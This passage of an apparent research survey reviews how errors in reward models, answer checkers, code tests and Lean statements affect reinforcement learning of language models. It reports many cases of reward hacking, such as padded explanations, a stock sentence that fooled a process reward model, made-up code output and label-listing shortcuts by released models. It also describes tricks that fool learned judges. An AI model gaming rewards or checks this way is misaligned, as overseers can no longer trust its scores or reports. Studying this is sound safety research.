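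Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the true score still rises by an average of half a point for each point the proxy score gains. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer improves the answer.

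Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They selected and reweighted sampled answers rather than training a policy. The best gold score a proxy could deliver grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If gains are strictly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises them by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, however, $\log M$ fitted almost as well.

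In their review of other work, Aouad and colleagues note that the same rise and fall appears when researchers train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Combining several reward models can reduce the problem.

In all these proxy experiments, the trusted score also came from a learned model, which has its own errors. On a task with exact rules, a program can compute the true reward instead.

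### Exact scores for explanations of access decisions

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) builds such a task from access control. A gate, an ordered list of rules, allows or blocks each request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, the tool and the target domain. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can compute the gate's decision on every one.

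The model has to explain a decision by citing the features that caused it. Suppose the first rule blocks any request that sends a password to an outside domain. For such a request, the password and the domain determine the decision, whatever the other eight features are. If neither is enough alone, the pair is a minimal sufficient reason.

The true reward combines two quantities. Precision, $P$, is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason. Recall, $R$, is the largest share of any one such reason that the explanation covers. The reward is

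$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. This is a process reward, because it scores the reasons for a decision as well as the decision itself.

The researchers then spoiled the reward in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each version for 150 steps. The model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and started with a true reward of 0.731 on gates it never trained on. The table shows the true reward after training, with two numbers where the researchers used two random seeds.

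| Reward used in training | True reward afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact process reward | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Language model reads which features the answer cites | 0.865 |
| One rule missing from the gate | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Some related features treated as the same | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Each feature misread 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Each feature misread 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Each feature misread 30% of the time | 0.641 |
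| Decision only | 0.714 |
| Recall only | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.667, 0.639 |

The sufficiency reward measures whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. It doesn't penalize irrelevant features, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one run, the proxy score reached 0.940 on the test gates while the true reward fell to 0.667. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when only three determined the decision. Its recall was 1 and its precision 3/8, so it would score about 0.55 under the exact reward but receive the maximum sufficiency reward. The recall-only reward led to the same padding.

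The decision-only reward failed in another way. Nearly every answer stated the right decision and earned full reward, so 137 of the 150 steps gave the model no signal. The check was accurate about the decision but did not assess the reasons, which the designers wanted to improve.

Some inaccurate rewards did little or no harm. Deleting one rule from a gate can change up to 10% of its decisions, yet models trained with a rule missing did about as well as those trained on the exact reward. Arunkumar and colleagues explain that the incomplete reward often gave the wrong score but usually ranked explanations in the right order. Training that compares answers within a group depends mainly on that order.

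Random misreading was more harmful than one would expect from its rate because each explanation involves ten features. If a program misreads each feature 15% of the time, it makes at least one mistake in about 80% of explanations.

### Predicting the damage before training

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each reward's selection error on explanations they had constructed. Selection error is the probability that a reward scores the worse of two explanations higher, with a tie counting as half. It was 0.504 for the decision-only reward, no better than choosing at random, and 0.208 for the sufficiency reward.

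They fitted a simple rule to the results:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

Damage is the true reward lost compared with training on the exact reward, $s$ is the selection error, and $u$ is the share of training steps that gave any signal. The slope $\beta$ of damage against the product $su$ was 1.81 for rewards that were too generous on average and 0.77 for those that were too strict. With $s = 0.2$ and $u = 0.6$, the predicted damage is 0.22 for a generous reward and 0.09 for a strict one. Generous rewards do more damage because they teach the model bad habits, whereas strict ones mostly leave good answers unrewarded.

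The direction of the damage is much better established than its size. When the researchers repeated the work with different software, hardware and training settings and a second base model, the slopes fell to about 0.57 and 0.18. The damage from sufficiency training fell from 0.218 in the original experiments to between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten repeat runs. It was above zero in all ten, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The researchers tested several possible causes of the smaller effect, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, but none explained it.

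They also gave the models 14 real sets of access rules. The padding carried over, but the padded explanations got the highest $F_1$ of any model tested, because citing nearly every feature lowered the score only slightly on those rules. Even an exactly computed score can fail to reflect a fault if its formula gives that fault little weight.

The language-model judge did no harm, but this is limited evidence that other judges would be harmless. The judge only had to read which features an explanation cited, while the exact program still decided which features mattered, and the result comes from a single run. The most damaging rewards in the table were hand-written programs, so a reward isn't safe just because it contains no learned model. The researchers only trained models with up to 4 billion parameters.

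### Process reward models as the training target

The score from a process reward model (PRM) can also rise without a gain in correctness. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They used GRPO, with a PRM's score as the only reward. When the PRM was Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never passed 4%.

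To find out what the model had learned, they had its answers to the 2025 examination rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average PRM scores were:

- 0.246 for the model before training
- 0.641 for the trained model
- 0.472 for the trained model's answers after rephrasing

Training had added 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that, so 43% of the gain depended on wording. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it isn't evidence of sounder reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero.

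A second PRM, from the Qwen family, failed in a simpler way. It scores each step for mistakes, and the lowest step score becomes the answer's reward. Within 100 training steps, the policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence earned nearly full reward because it contains no mistake.

Tiwari and colleagues trained a small model only on scores from a process reward model (PRM), using problems that were far too hard for it. Accuracy might have stayed near zero even if the reward had checked final answers. Their runs show that a PRM's score can rise with almost no improvement in correctness, but they don't show how much better another reward would have done.

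*VeriGate* includes that comparison. One set of runs used a final-answer check as the reward, another used the product of a PRM's step scores, and a third used that product only when every answer in a group failed the check. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on the harder MATH-500.

| Policy | Training reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
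| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Final answer | 71.1 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | PRM | 31.2 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | PRM only when every answer fails | 71.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Final answer | 92.3 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PRM | 92.0 | 61.0 |

The scores of 71% and 31% come from separate training runs, so they don't measure one model's decline. The PRM reward greatly harmed the smaller model but made almost no difference to the larger one.

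Scores from a second PRM, not used in training, helped show that the small model had learned the quirks of the first. The model trained on the PRM product scored 0.51 under the training PRM and 0.03 under the second PRM. A model trained with *VeriGate*'s method, which uses step scores only when every answer fails, scored 0.20 under the training PRM and 0.14 under the second. Both models got fewer than 2% of the answers right in that test, so the higher score under the second PRM didn't mean more correct answers.

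Using a PRM only on groups with no right answer removed nearly all the damage on these two benchmarks, so a PRM's effect depends heavily on how the trainer uses it.

Language-model judges can fail in similar ways. Gupta and Joshi describe training runs in which policies collapsed into giving empty or stock answers that the judge kept accepting.

### One task with many kinds of error

These studies differ in their tasks, models and training methods, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the reward's errors. Egashira and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied only the reward's errors. Their models added and subtracted decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program checked the answers exactly, and the researchers altered its results according to a chosen rule.

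The table shows the share of correct first attempts after 500 training steps for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B.

| Verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
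| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by only 3 points, while accepting every answer that contained the word "python" destroyed its ability to do the task. The effect of rewarding a word depended on what models wrote along with it. Models that learned to write "Certainly" usually put it in front of ordinary working. Models that learned to write "python" wrote code and then made up its output, so the reward reinforced a worse way of doing arithmetic.

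Narrowing the range of wrong answers that a verifier accepts can make training results worse. When the verifier accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one, progress stopped early because almost every answer soon earned a reward. The researchers then halved the accepted range by allowing errors in only one direction. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but training ended with lower accuracy, especially for OLMo. The one-sided range probably taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

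How often the policy already uses a trigger also affects whether it learns to exploit the loophole. Egashira and colleagues trained 51 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Answers containing "reason step by" and "let me verify" were worse than average by about the same amount, but the untrained model used the first phrase in 12.8% of its answers and the second in 5.9%. The model rewarded for "reason step by" learned to repeat the prompt endlessly, and its accuracy fell to 2%. The model trained with "let me verify" did not exploit the loophole and reached 89% accuracy.

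The same fault can also severely harm one model without affecting another. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the loophole had no effect on it. Testing the verifier alone would not have revealed this difference.

The models were better able to recover from false negatives. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo instead inserted repetitive words that caused the language detector to make errors. Both models found a way to earn reward for right answers, but they also learned unwanted behaviors.

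When training had stalled, using an exact verifier on one step in every ten was enough to restore most of the lost progress. Preventing the "python" collapse required the exact verifier on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

The broad pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But the researchers designed these errors themselves and made most of them perfectly consistent. When "python" earned a false reward only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally. Faults in real verifiers may be less regular and so harder for a model to learn.

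### Large errors with little effect

Some models have improved in training despite very high error rates in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi summarize an experiment by Lv et al. that rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct.

On the reversed questions, $J$ was −1, so a model with separate parameters for each question would have got worse on them. A language model uses the same parameters for every question, so what it learned from the correctly marked 60% could outweigh what it learned from the reversed 40%. This also helps to explain why the model learned nothing when half the questions were reversed and the average $J$ was zero.

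The result doesn't establish a safe error rate for other models. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv et al. reversed the rewards for only 30% of questions. The benchmark is also in doubt, because Gupta and Joshi report that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21 points on MATH-500 from purely random rewards. Researchers disagree about why, but the model may have seen the problems before.

The distribution of reward errors can matter more than their number. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, reversing the rewards of whole groups of answers at rates up to 15% lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing the rewards of 10% of individual answers lowered them by 3 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that a group of eight failures still has eight equal rewards after a complete reversal, so it has no effect on training. Reversing only one reward in that group makes a failed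 answer look like a rare success.

### Weak tests on real programming tasks

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examined naturally occurring reward errors. The MBPP benchmark of short Python tasks has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass them all. A later project added about 105 tests per task. The experiment trained two sets of models on the same 250 tasks, with the same seeds and settings. One set was rewarded for passing the original tests and the other for passing the added ones.

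The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but on new tasks the models trained on the stronger tests were only 0.2 points better, with a 90% interval from −0.4 to 0.7. The study's design and main analysis were fixed in advance, and differences of up to 1.5 points were to be treated as negligible. The differences for two other model families were also within that margin.

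A review of 2,821 false positives, meaning programs that were rewarded but failed the stricter additional tests, found that about 48% were definitely wrong. For most of the others, it was unclear whether the program was at fault. Even so, the models didn't produce more false positives as training went on, and the untrained models had already made the same errors.

This fits Li and colleagues' suggestion that weak tests accept different wrong programs on different tasks. In the largest category of false positives, all 55 programs were different. A model can pad its explanation of any access decision, but it can't reuse a program that happens to pass three tests for one task to solve the next.

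A simple check before training also predicted which tasks would produce false rewards. The study sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false rewards each task produced during training, but it did not predict whether the model would get worse.

The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps. Gupta and Joshi report that false positives still hadn't increased after 800 steps. A more capable model might find a trick that works across many tasks, especially if it could change the tests or read their expected outputs.

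## Audits of how often reward models and checkers are wrong

An audit measures how often a verifier is wrong without training a model. Researchers run the verifier on a fixed set of answers and compare its verdicts with the correct ones. This takes much less compute than a training run, and it provides the error rates that the theory uses as inputs.

Many audits report a verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and its recall, the share of correct answers that it accepts. Precision partly depends on how often the model answers correctly, so a verifier with fixed error rates has lower precision on a weak model's answers than on a strong model's.

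Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey covers 58 studies that measure, exploit or correct errors in automatic rewards. They conclude that whether a verifier mostly accepts wrong answers or mostly rejects right ones depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model. They compare only the direction of effects, not their size, because the studies use different models and treat different things as ground truth.

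### Error rates by type of verifier

The table combines results from four papers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based answer checkers. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) used two Qwen3 models to evaluate code tests, a partial puzzle check and a language model's checks of its own answers. El Mansouri and colleagues tested the three reward models after turning their scores into yes-or-no verdicts. The MATH-500 figures come from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), as Gupta and Joshi report them.

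| Verifier | Answers tested | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checkers | Mathematics | Not reported | 7–14% | About 1% or less |
| Rule-based answer checkers | General science | Not reported | 42–65% | 2% or less |
| Public code tests | CodeContests | 9% | None | 20–21% |
| Public code tests | TACO | 12–18% | None | 65–67% |
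| Check of some puzzle rules | ZebraLogic | 44–65% | None | 73–78% |
| Language model checking its own answers | OlympiadBench | 88–91% | Under 1% | 44–46% |
| Language-model verifier | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | Not reported |
| AceMath-7B reward model | GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model | GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B reward model | APPS (code) | 53% | 23.3% | 41% |

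The last column for the reward models assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers, as in the test set.

### Answer checkers

Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject right answers written in an unexpected form. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a checker rejected an angle of 45° because the answer key had π/4.

Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was correct by comparing it with the key, and two people agreed closely with its labels on a sample of 1,000. In mathematics, the checker that mostly compares strings rejected 14% of correct answers on average, while the two that also interpret mathematical notation rejected 7% to 8%. All three did much worse on general science, where answers vary more in form.

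How often a checker errs also depends on its configuration, not only on the library it uses. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that tested checkers on reference answers rewritten in mathematically identical forms, so every rejection was a mistake. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and two configurations of the same library disagreed on half of the rewrites.

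On hard problems, random rejections at the rates found in mathematics would slow training only slightly. However, Huang and colleagues found that recall fell as the models writing the answers got stronger. They attribute this to stronger models solving more complex problems, whose answers are harder to match with rules.

### Code tests and partial checks

Test suites usually make the opposite mistake and accept incorrect programs, because a program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs. If a program fails a sound test, it is definitely wrong.

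Public tests accepted a similar share of wrong programs on CodeContests and TACO, two sets of programming problems, but rewards based on those tests were far less reliable on TACO. The figures from Xu and colleagues imply that Qwen3-4B wrote a correct program about 25% of the time on CodeContests and 6% on TACO. Because so few of the TACO programs were correct, about two thirds of those that passed were wrong.

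Audits of code tests usually treat a larger test suite as correct, but that suite can be wrong too. Gupta and Joshi report that the original MBPP tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger suite rejected. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports a review that confirmed about 48% of such programs as wrong, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. The interval is wide because the disputed programs came in clusters from the same tasks. Adding tests to catch wrong programs can also cause correct ones to fail. In a different audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to close loopholes were defective and rejected the reference solution.

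For ZebraLogic, Xu and colleagues deliberately checked only the format of an answer and whether its values were allowed. A similar check for the three-house puzzle might require one person, one pet and one drink in each house, with no repeats. It would accept all 216 arrangements, although only one fits the clues. A program that has the solution can check these puzzles completely, so the high error rate comes from the missing rules, not from a limit of symbolic checking.

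Another logic benchmark requires models to find a general rule that explains some labeled examples, but its checker tests only whether the output gives the right labels. A model can therefore pass by listing the labels without finding a rule. Gupta and Joshi report that one model trained with RLVR did this on up to 74% of hard tasks.

### Learned judges

On MATH-500, the AceMath reward model rejects far more right answers than the language-model verifier does, but it would probably be the better source of rewards on hard problems. Their values of $J$ are similar, at 0.59 for AceMath and 0.50 for the verifier. If the errors were random and 1% of answers were right, training with AceMath would need about 7 times as many answers as training with an exact verifier. Training with the language-model verifier would need about 90 times as many, because it accepts a third of all wrong answers.

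That comparison is rough because the two audits used different answers. El Mansouri and colleagues created wrong answers by changing numbers in correct solutions or adding bugs to correct programs, and a policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot. The error rates also depend on the cutoff for accepting an answer. A lower cutoff for AceMath would reject fewer right answers but accept more wrong ones.

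Language models were especially poor at finding mistakes in their own olympiad solutions. The Qwen3 models flagged only 9% to 13% of wrong answers, which puts $J$ at about 0.1. But 96% to 97% of the answers they flagged were wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore designed a training method that makes rejected answers less likely without directly rewarding the accepted ones.

### Finding the first wrong step

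A process reward model (PRM) has a harder task than a judge of final answers because it has to assess every step. If a PRM judges each step correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will accept every step of a correct 20-step solution only 36% of the time.

ProcessBench, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in December 2024, tests whether a model can identify the first mistake in a worked solution or report that there is none. It has 3,400 solutions, mostly to competition problems, and human experts marked the first mistake in each flawed one. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on those without mistakes, so a model that never finds a mistake scores zero.

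Most PRMs of the time did poorly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. General language models prompted to criticize each solution did better, and among these OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, did better than GPT-4o. A PRM that the team trained on PRM800K, a large set of human labels for solution steps, also beat the existing PRMs. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of those labels are wrong.

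These results are from 2024 models and cover only mathematics, so they can't show how well current models find errors in logic puzzles or plans. Policies still had difficulty locating errors in the 2026 restart experiments, where about half of the restart points they chose came after the first error.

### What a Lean proof certifies

A proof checker such as Lean avoids many of these problems because it can verify every step exactly. However, it certifies only that a proof establishes a formal statement, so someone still has to check that the statement matches the intended problem.

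Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five widely used Lean benchmarks and found several ways in which the statements go wrong:

- **Missing conditions.** An exercise in ProofNet concerns finite-dimensional vector spaces, but its Lean version leaves out "finite-dimensional".
- **Unexpected arithmetic.** For natural numbers in Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0. The statement $n - 3 + 3 = n$ is therefore false when $n = 2$, because the left side equals 3.
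- **Contradictory assumptions.** An earlier version of a CombiBench problem had assumptions that nothing could satisfy, so any conclusion followed from them.
- **Errors in the source.** A ProverBench problem about the equation $x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 4xy$ has two variables the wrong way round in its solution formula, so a faithful translation into Lean is false too.

The researchers ran automated checks on 13 versions of the five benchmarks, containing 10,318 problems in total, and got 4,833 findings. These can't be read as a count of faulty problems, because several versions contain the same problems, one problem can produce several findings, and many findings are only warnings, such as when Lean can't automatically prove that a divisor isn't zero. Only 398 findings came with a machine-checkable certificate of a fault. ProverBench accounted for 208 of those, mostly because it declared statements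 as axioms, which a model can cite without proof.

Faulty theorem statements can make a reward too strict or too generous. If a statement is false, every honest attempt fails and the model learns nothing from it. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements that two provers had failed to solve, one prover solved three and the other solved two. If a statement is weaker than intended, a model can earn full reward for proving an easier theorem. Aristotle, an AI system for Lean, resolved a weaker form of a problem than the mathematician Paul Erdős had intended when he posed it, and nobody noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof.

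The software around Lean's core checker can fail as well. In versions before 4.20.0, a bug caused one tactic to report success for a proof that the core had not properly checked. At least three proofs attributed to DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

Language models can help find faulty statements, but people still have to review the results. On a set of 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. Comparing a model's translation with a reference theorem, as in AIProver, can catch mistranslations automatically, provided the reference is correct.

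### Attacking a checker before training

Ordinary audits test verifiers on answers that nobody designed to fool them. Fuzz testing, a common method for finding software bugs, instead runs a program on many unusual inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzz testing to verifiers for mathematics, code and tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to other software).

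The method starts with a task whose answer is known and creates altered answers, such as a solution with two contradictory results or a program that prints the expected output instead of returning it. The verifier under test and a stricter verifier then check each answer. If the verifier under test accepts an answer that the stricter one rejects, it may have a loophole.

Ray first tested deliberately faulty verifiers, which accepted 83% of wrong mathematics answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs. These rates don't indicate how common such faults are in practice. Ray also measured which repairs helped most. In mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced false positives from 83% to 23%, and comparing numbers more strictly removed the rest. For code, ignoring printed output reduced false positives from 55% to 26%, and hidden tests removed the rest.

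Existing tools had problems too. The math-verify library accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer, so whether they count as wrong depends on the format the designer requires. A checker based on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60, but could read only 76 of the 100 test answers, compared with 90 for math-verify. A third tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls because it couldn't read any of them, so its false positive rate of zero doesn't show that it can recognize a bad call.

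The math-verify library was among the rule-based checkers with a precision of about 99% in the audit by Huang and colleagues. That result is compatible with the other audit's because Huang and colleagues used answers that models wrote naturally, while the other audit used answers that a program designed to expose faults. A policy starts training with natural answers but may gradually find answers that trigger such faults.

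Language-model judges can be much easier to fool. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of trick on 471 problems, and one kind fooled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B 77.9% of the time. xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, accepted at most 1.1% of answers for each of the main kinds of trick. Code tests can also be fooled. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated attacker found a wrong patch that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. With one attempt per task, it succeeded on 18.4%.

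### Why audits may not predict training

A verifier's error rates can change as a policy improves, even if the verifier stays the same. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of a language-model verifier that had no reference answers. As the models writing the answers got stronger, its false positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepted) rose from 32% to 83%. It also rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. The study compared different models rather than following one policy through training, so it is only indirect evidence that error rates change this way during reinforcement learning.

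An average error rate also doesn't show how errors are distributed across problems. In one audit of rule-based checkers, mistakes tended to cluster among eight answers to the same problem, with a correlation of 0.53. A checker that rejects 10% of right answers overall may therefore reject every right answer to some problems, so the policy can't learn to solve them.

Higher accuracy in an audit doesn't guarantee better training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to act as a verifier, which raised its recall on difficult cases from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. But the fine-tuning also increased how often misleading opening phrases fooled it, from 22% to 35%. When they used it to supply rewards, the policy eventually learned to exploit it with single symbols and meaningless text. Egashira and colleagues likewise warn against choosing verifiers by their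 average error rate at the start of training.

Attack tests can also exaggerate the danger. The original version of that small model was also easy to fool, but the policy never exploited it during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy wasn't strong enough to find the tricks.

A verifier's accuracy is a rough guide to whether it is usable. In one study that Gupta and Joshi summarize, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But xVerify, which was far more accurate than math-verify in an audit, improved training results by only 0.8 points.

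Developers who want to predict training outcomes from audits also have evidence from only a few kinds of model. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most tasks were mathematical, and the trained models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. Results can differ greatly between models. In one experiment, researchers trained six models on examples that included a small amount of reward hacking. During later reinforcement learning, two Qwen models began to hack the reward within 100 steps, while Llama-3.1-8B hacked it little or not at all.

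## Evidence from released models and developers' own reports

Developers train released models on a much larger scale than most of the experiments described so far, so these models can show whether the same problems arise in practice. But outsiders can usually examine only a finished model's answers, and developers decide how much to disclose about training. Their reports also rarely compare runs that differ only in the reward.

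### Listing the trains instead of finding a rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested released models on puzzles that require finding a general rule. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and gives each train's direction, east or west. The model has to write the shortest logical rule that explains the directions.

In the simplest example, `train0` has a red car and goes east, while `train1` has a blue car and goes west. A correct answer is:

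`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).`

In words, a train goes east if it has a red car. But a model can also write:

`eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).`

This only repeats the labels from the question. A verifier that checks whether the answer gives each train the right label will accept both.

Helff and colleagues tell them apart by running the same answer on a renamed copy of the puzzle. `train0` becomes `t1`, `train1` becomes `t2`, and the cars also get new names but keep their colors and other properties. The red-car rule still works because it doesn't mention any particular train, while the list of labels fails because the new puzzle has no `train0`. An answer that passes on the original puzzle but fails on the copy counts as a shortcut. The test needs only the model's output, so it works on closed models.

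Some shortcuts looked more like rules. In one puzzle, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it has any of several cars it listed by name. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may push models to hide such shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that the model was prompted for a rule, and this answer has the form of one.

Renaming doesn't catch every way of avoiding the task. A model could describe each eastbound train by its full set of colors, lengths and loads, and that answer would still pass after the renaming without capturing any general pattern. Probably only a test on new trains would expose it.

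### Which released models took the shortcut

The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles at four levels of difficulty, and each model gave one answer per puzzle. The table shows some of the results. The column for the labels-only check counts both genuine rules and shortcuts.

| Model | Genuine rule, hardest 250 | Shortcuts, hardest 250 | Would pass a labels-only check, hardest 250 | Shortcuts, all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
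| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 68% | 83 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 30% | 32 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 184 | 77% | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 5% | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 7% | 0 | 7% | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 1% | 0 |

If answers were checked only against the labels, GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, would rank well above GPT-5 on the hardest puzzles, even though GPT-5-nano found a genuine rule for only 3% of them. GPT-5-nano also produced about three quarters of all the shortcuts in the study, so the shortcut totals mostly reflect that model.

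GPT-5-mini took more shortcuts at higher reasoning effort. It took none at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high, though the counts by difficulty add up to 83. Helff and colleagues suggest that models may use some of the extra computation to find and exploit shortcuts. But most of it seems to have improved GPT-5-mini's answers. Between low and high effort, the number of puzzles it solved with a genuine rule rose by about 250, three times the increase in shortcuts.

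Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They class the GPT-5 reasoning models and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 family as trained with RLVR, and the GPT-4 models, GPT-4.5 and Mistral's small Ministral models as trained without it. None of the models in the second group took shortcuts.

This comparison is weak evidence about the cause because the groups differ in much more than RLVR. OpenAI hasn't published its training methods, so the labels for its models are presumptions. GPT-4o wrote about 0.3 million tokens over the whole benchmark, while GPT-5-mini at high effort wrote 13.1 million, so GPT-4o had far less room to try a rule, fail and fall back on a list. The Ministral models were also at a disadvantage because only 47% to 61% of their answers were valid logic programs, and invalid programs can't pass any check.

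RLVR also didn't always lead to shortcuts. Neither Olmo 3 7B nor Olmo 3 32B took any, although the 32B model wrote more tokens than GPT-5-mini.

Two Olmo models allow a closer comparison. Olmo 3.1 32B had the same training setup as Olmo 3 32B but more RLVR, and it took 13 shortcuts, while Olmo 3 32B took none. The difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance in individual answers, but 13 in 1,000 is still a low rate, and the comparison covers only one pair of models.

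The models also may not have been exploiting a verifier. A model that can't find a rule may list the examples just to give a partial answer. Helff and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't show whether a model reasons explicitly about the shortcut.

### Two training runs with different verifiers

A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the train puzzles, using the Olmo developers' RLVR setup. The runs differed only in whether the verifier checked the labels on the original puzzle or on a renamed copy.

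In the labels-only run, the two verifiers' scores rose together for about 250 steps. After that, the labels-only score kept climbing while the score on renamed puzzles leveled off. By step 500, the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero.

Listing the labels works on every train puzzle, so this agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that a wrong answer can spread when a verifier accepts it on many prompts.

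The repair needed no step scores or learned judge, because the program only had to run each answer on a second version of the puzzle. The experiment changed the accuracy of the reward, which still applied to whole answers rather than individual steps.

The experiment used each verifier in only one training run, on one kind of puzzle, so the size of the gap is uncertain. It shows that a labels-only reward can produce the shortcut, but not that OpenAI used such a reward for GPT-5.

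### Why DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for reasoning

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a developer's choice of reward in unusual detail. DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. The reward gave equal weight to reaching a correct result and putting the reasoning inside the required tags. Over 10,400 training steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers, and its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

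That is strong evidence that sparse outcome rewards can work at scale on long answers. But correct answers weren't rare at the start of training. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and if every answer to every question had a 15.6% chance of being correct, all 16 would be wrong only about 7% of the time.

Weaker models fared worse in DeepSeek's earlier attempts. Models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful gains on AIME and began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Size wasn't the only factor, since a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that already specialized in mathematics reached 22.3% after similar training, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

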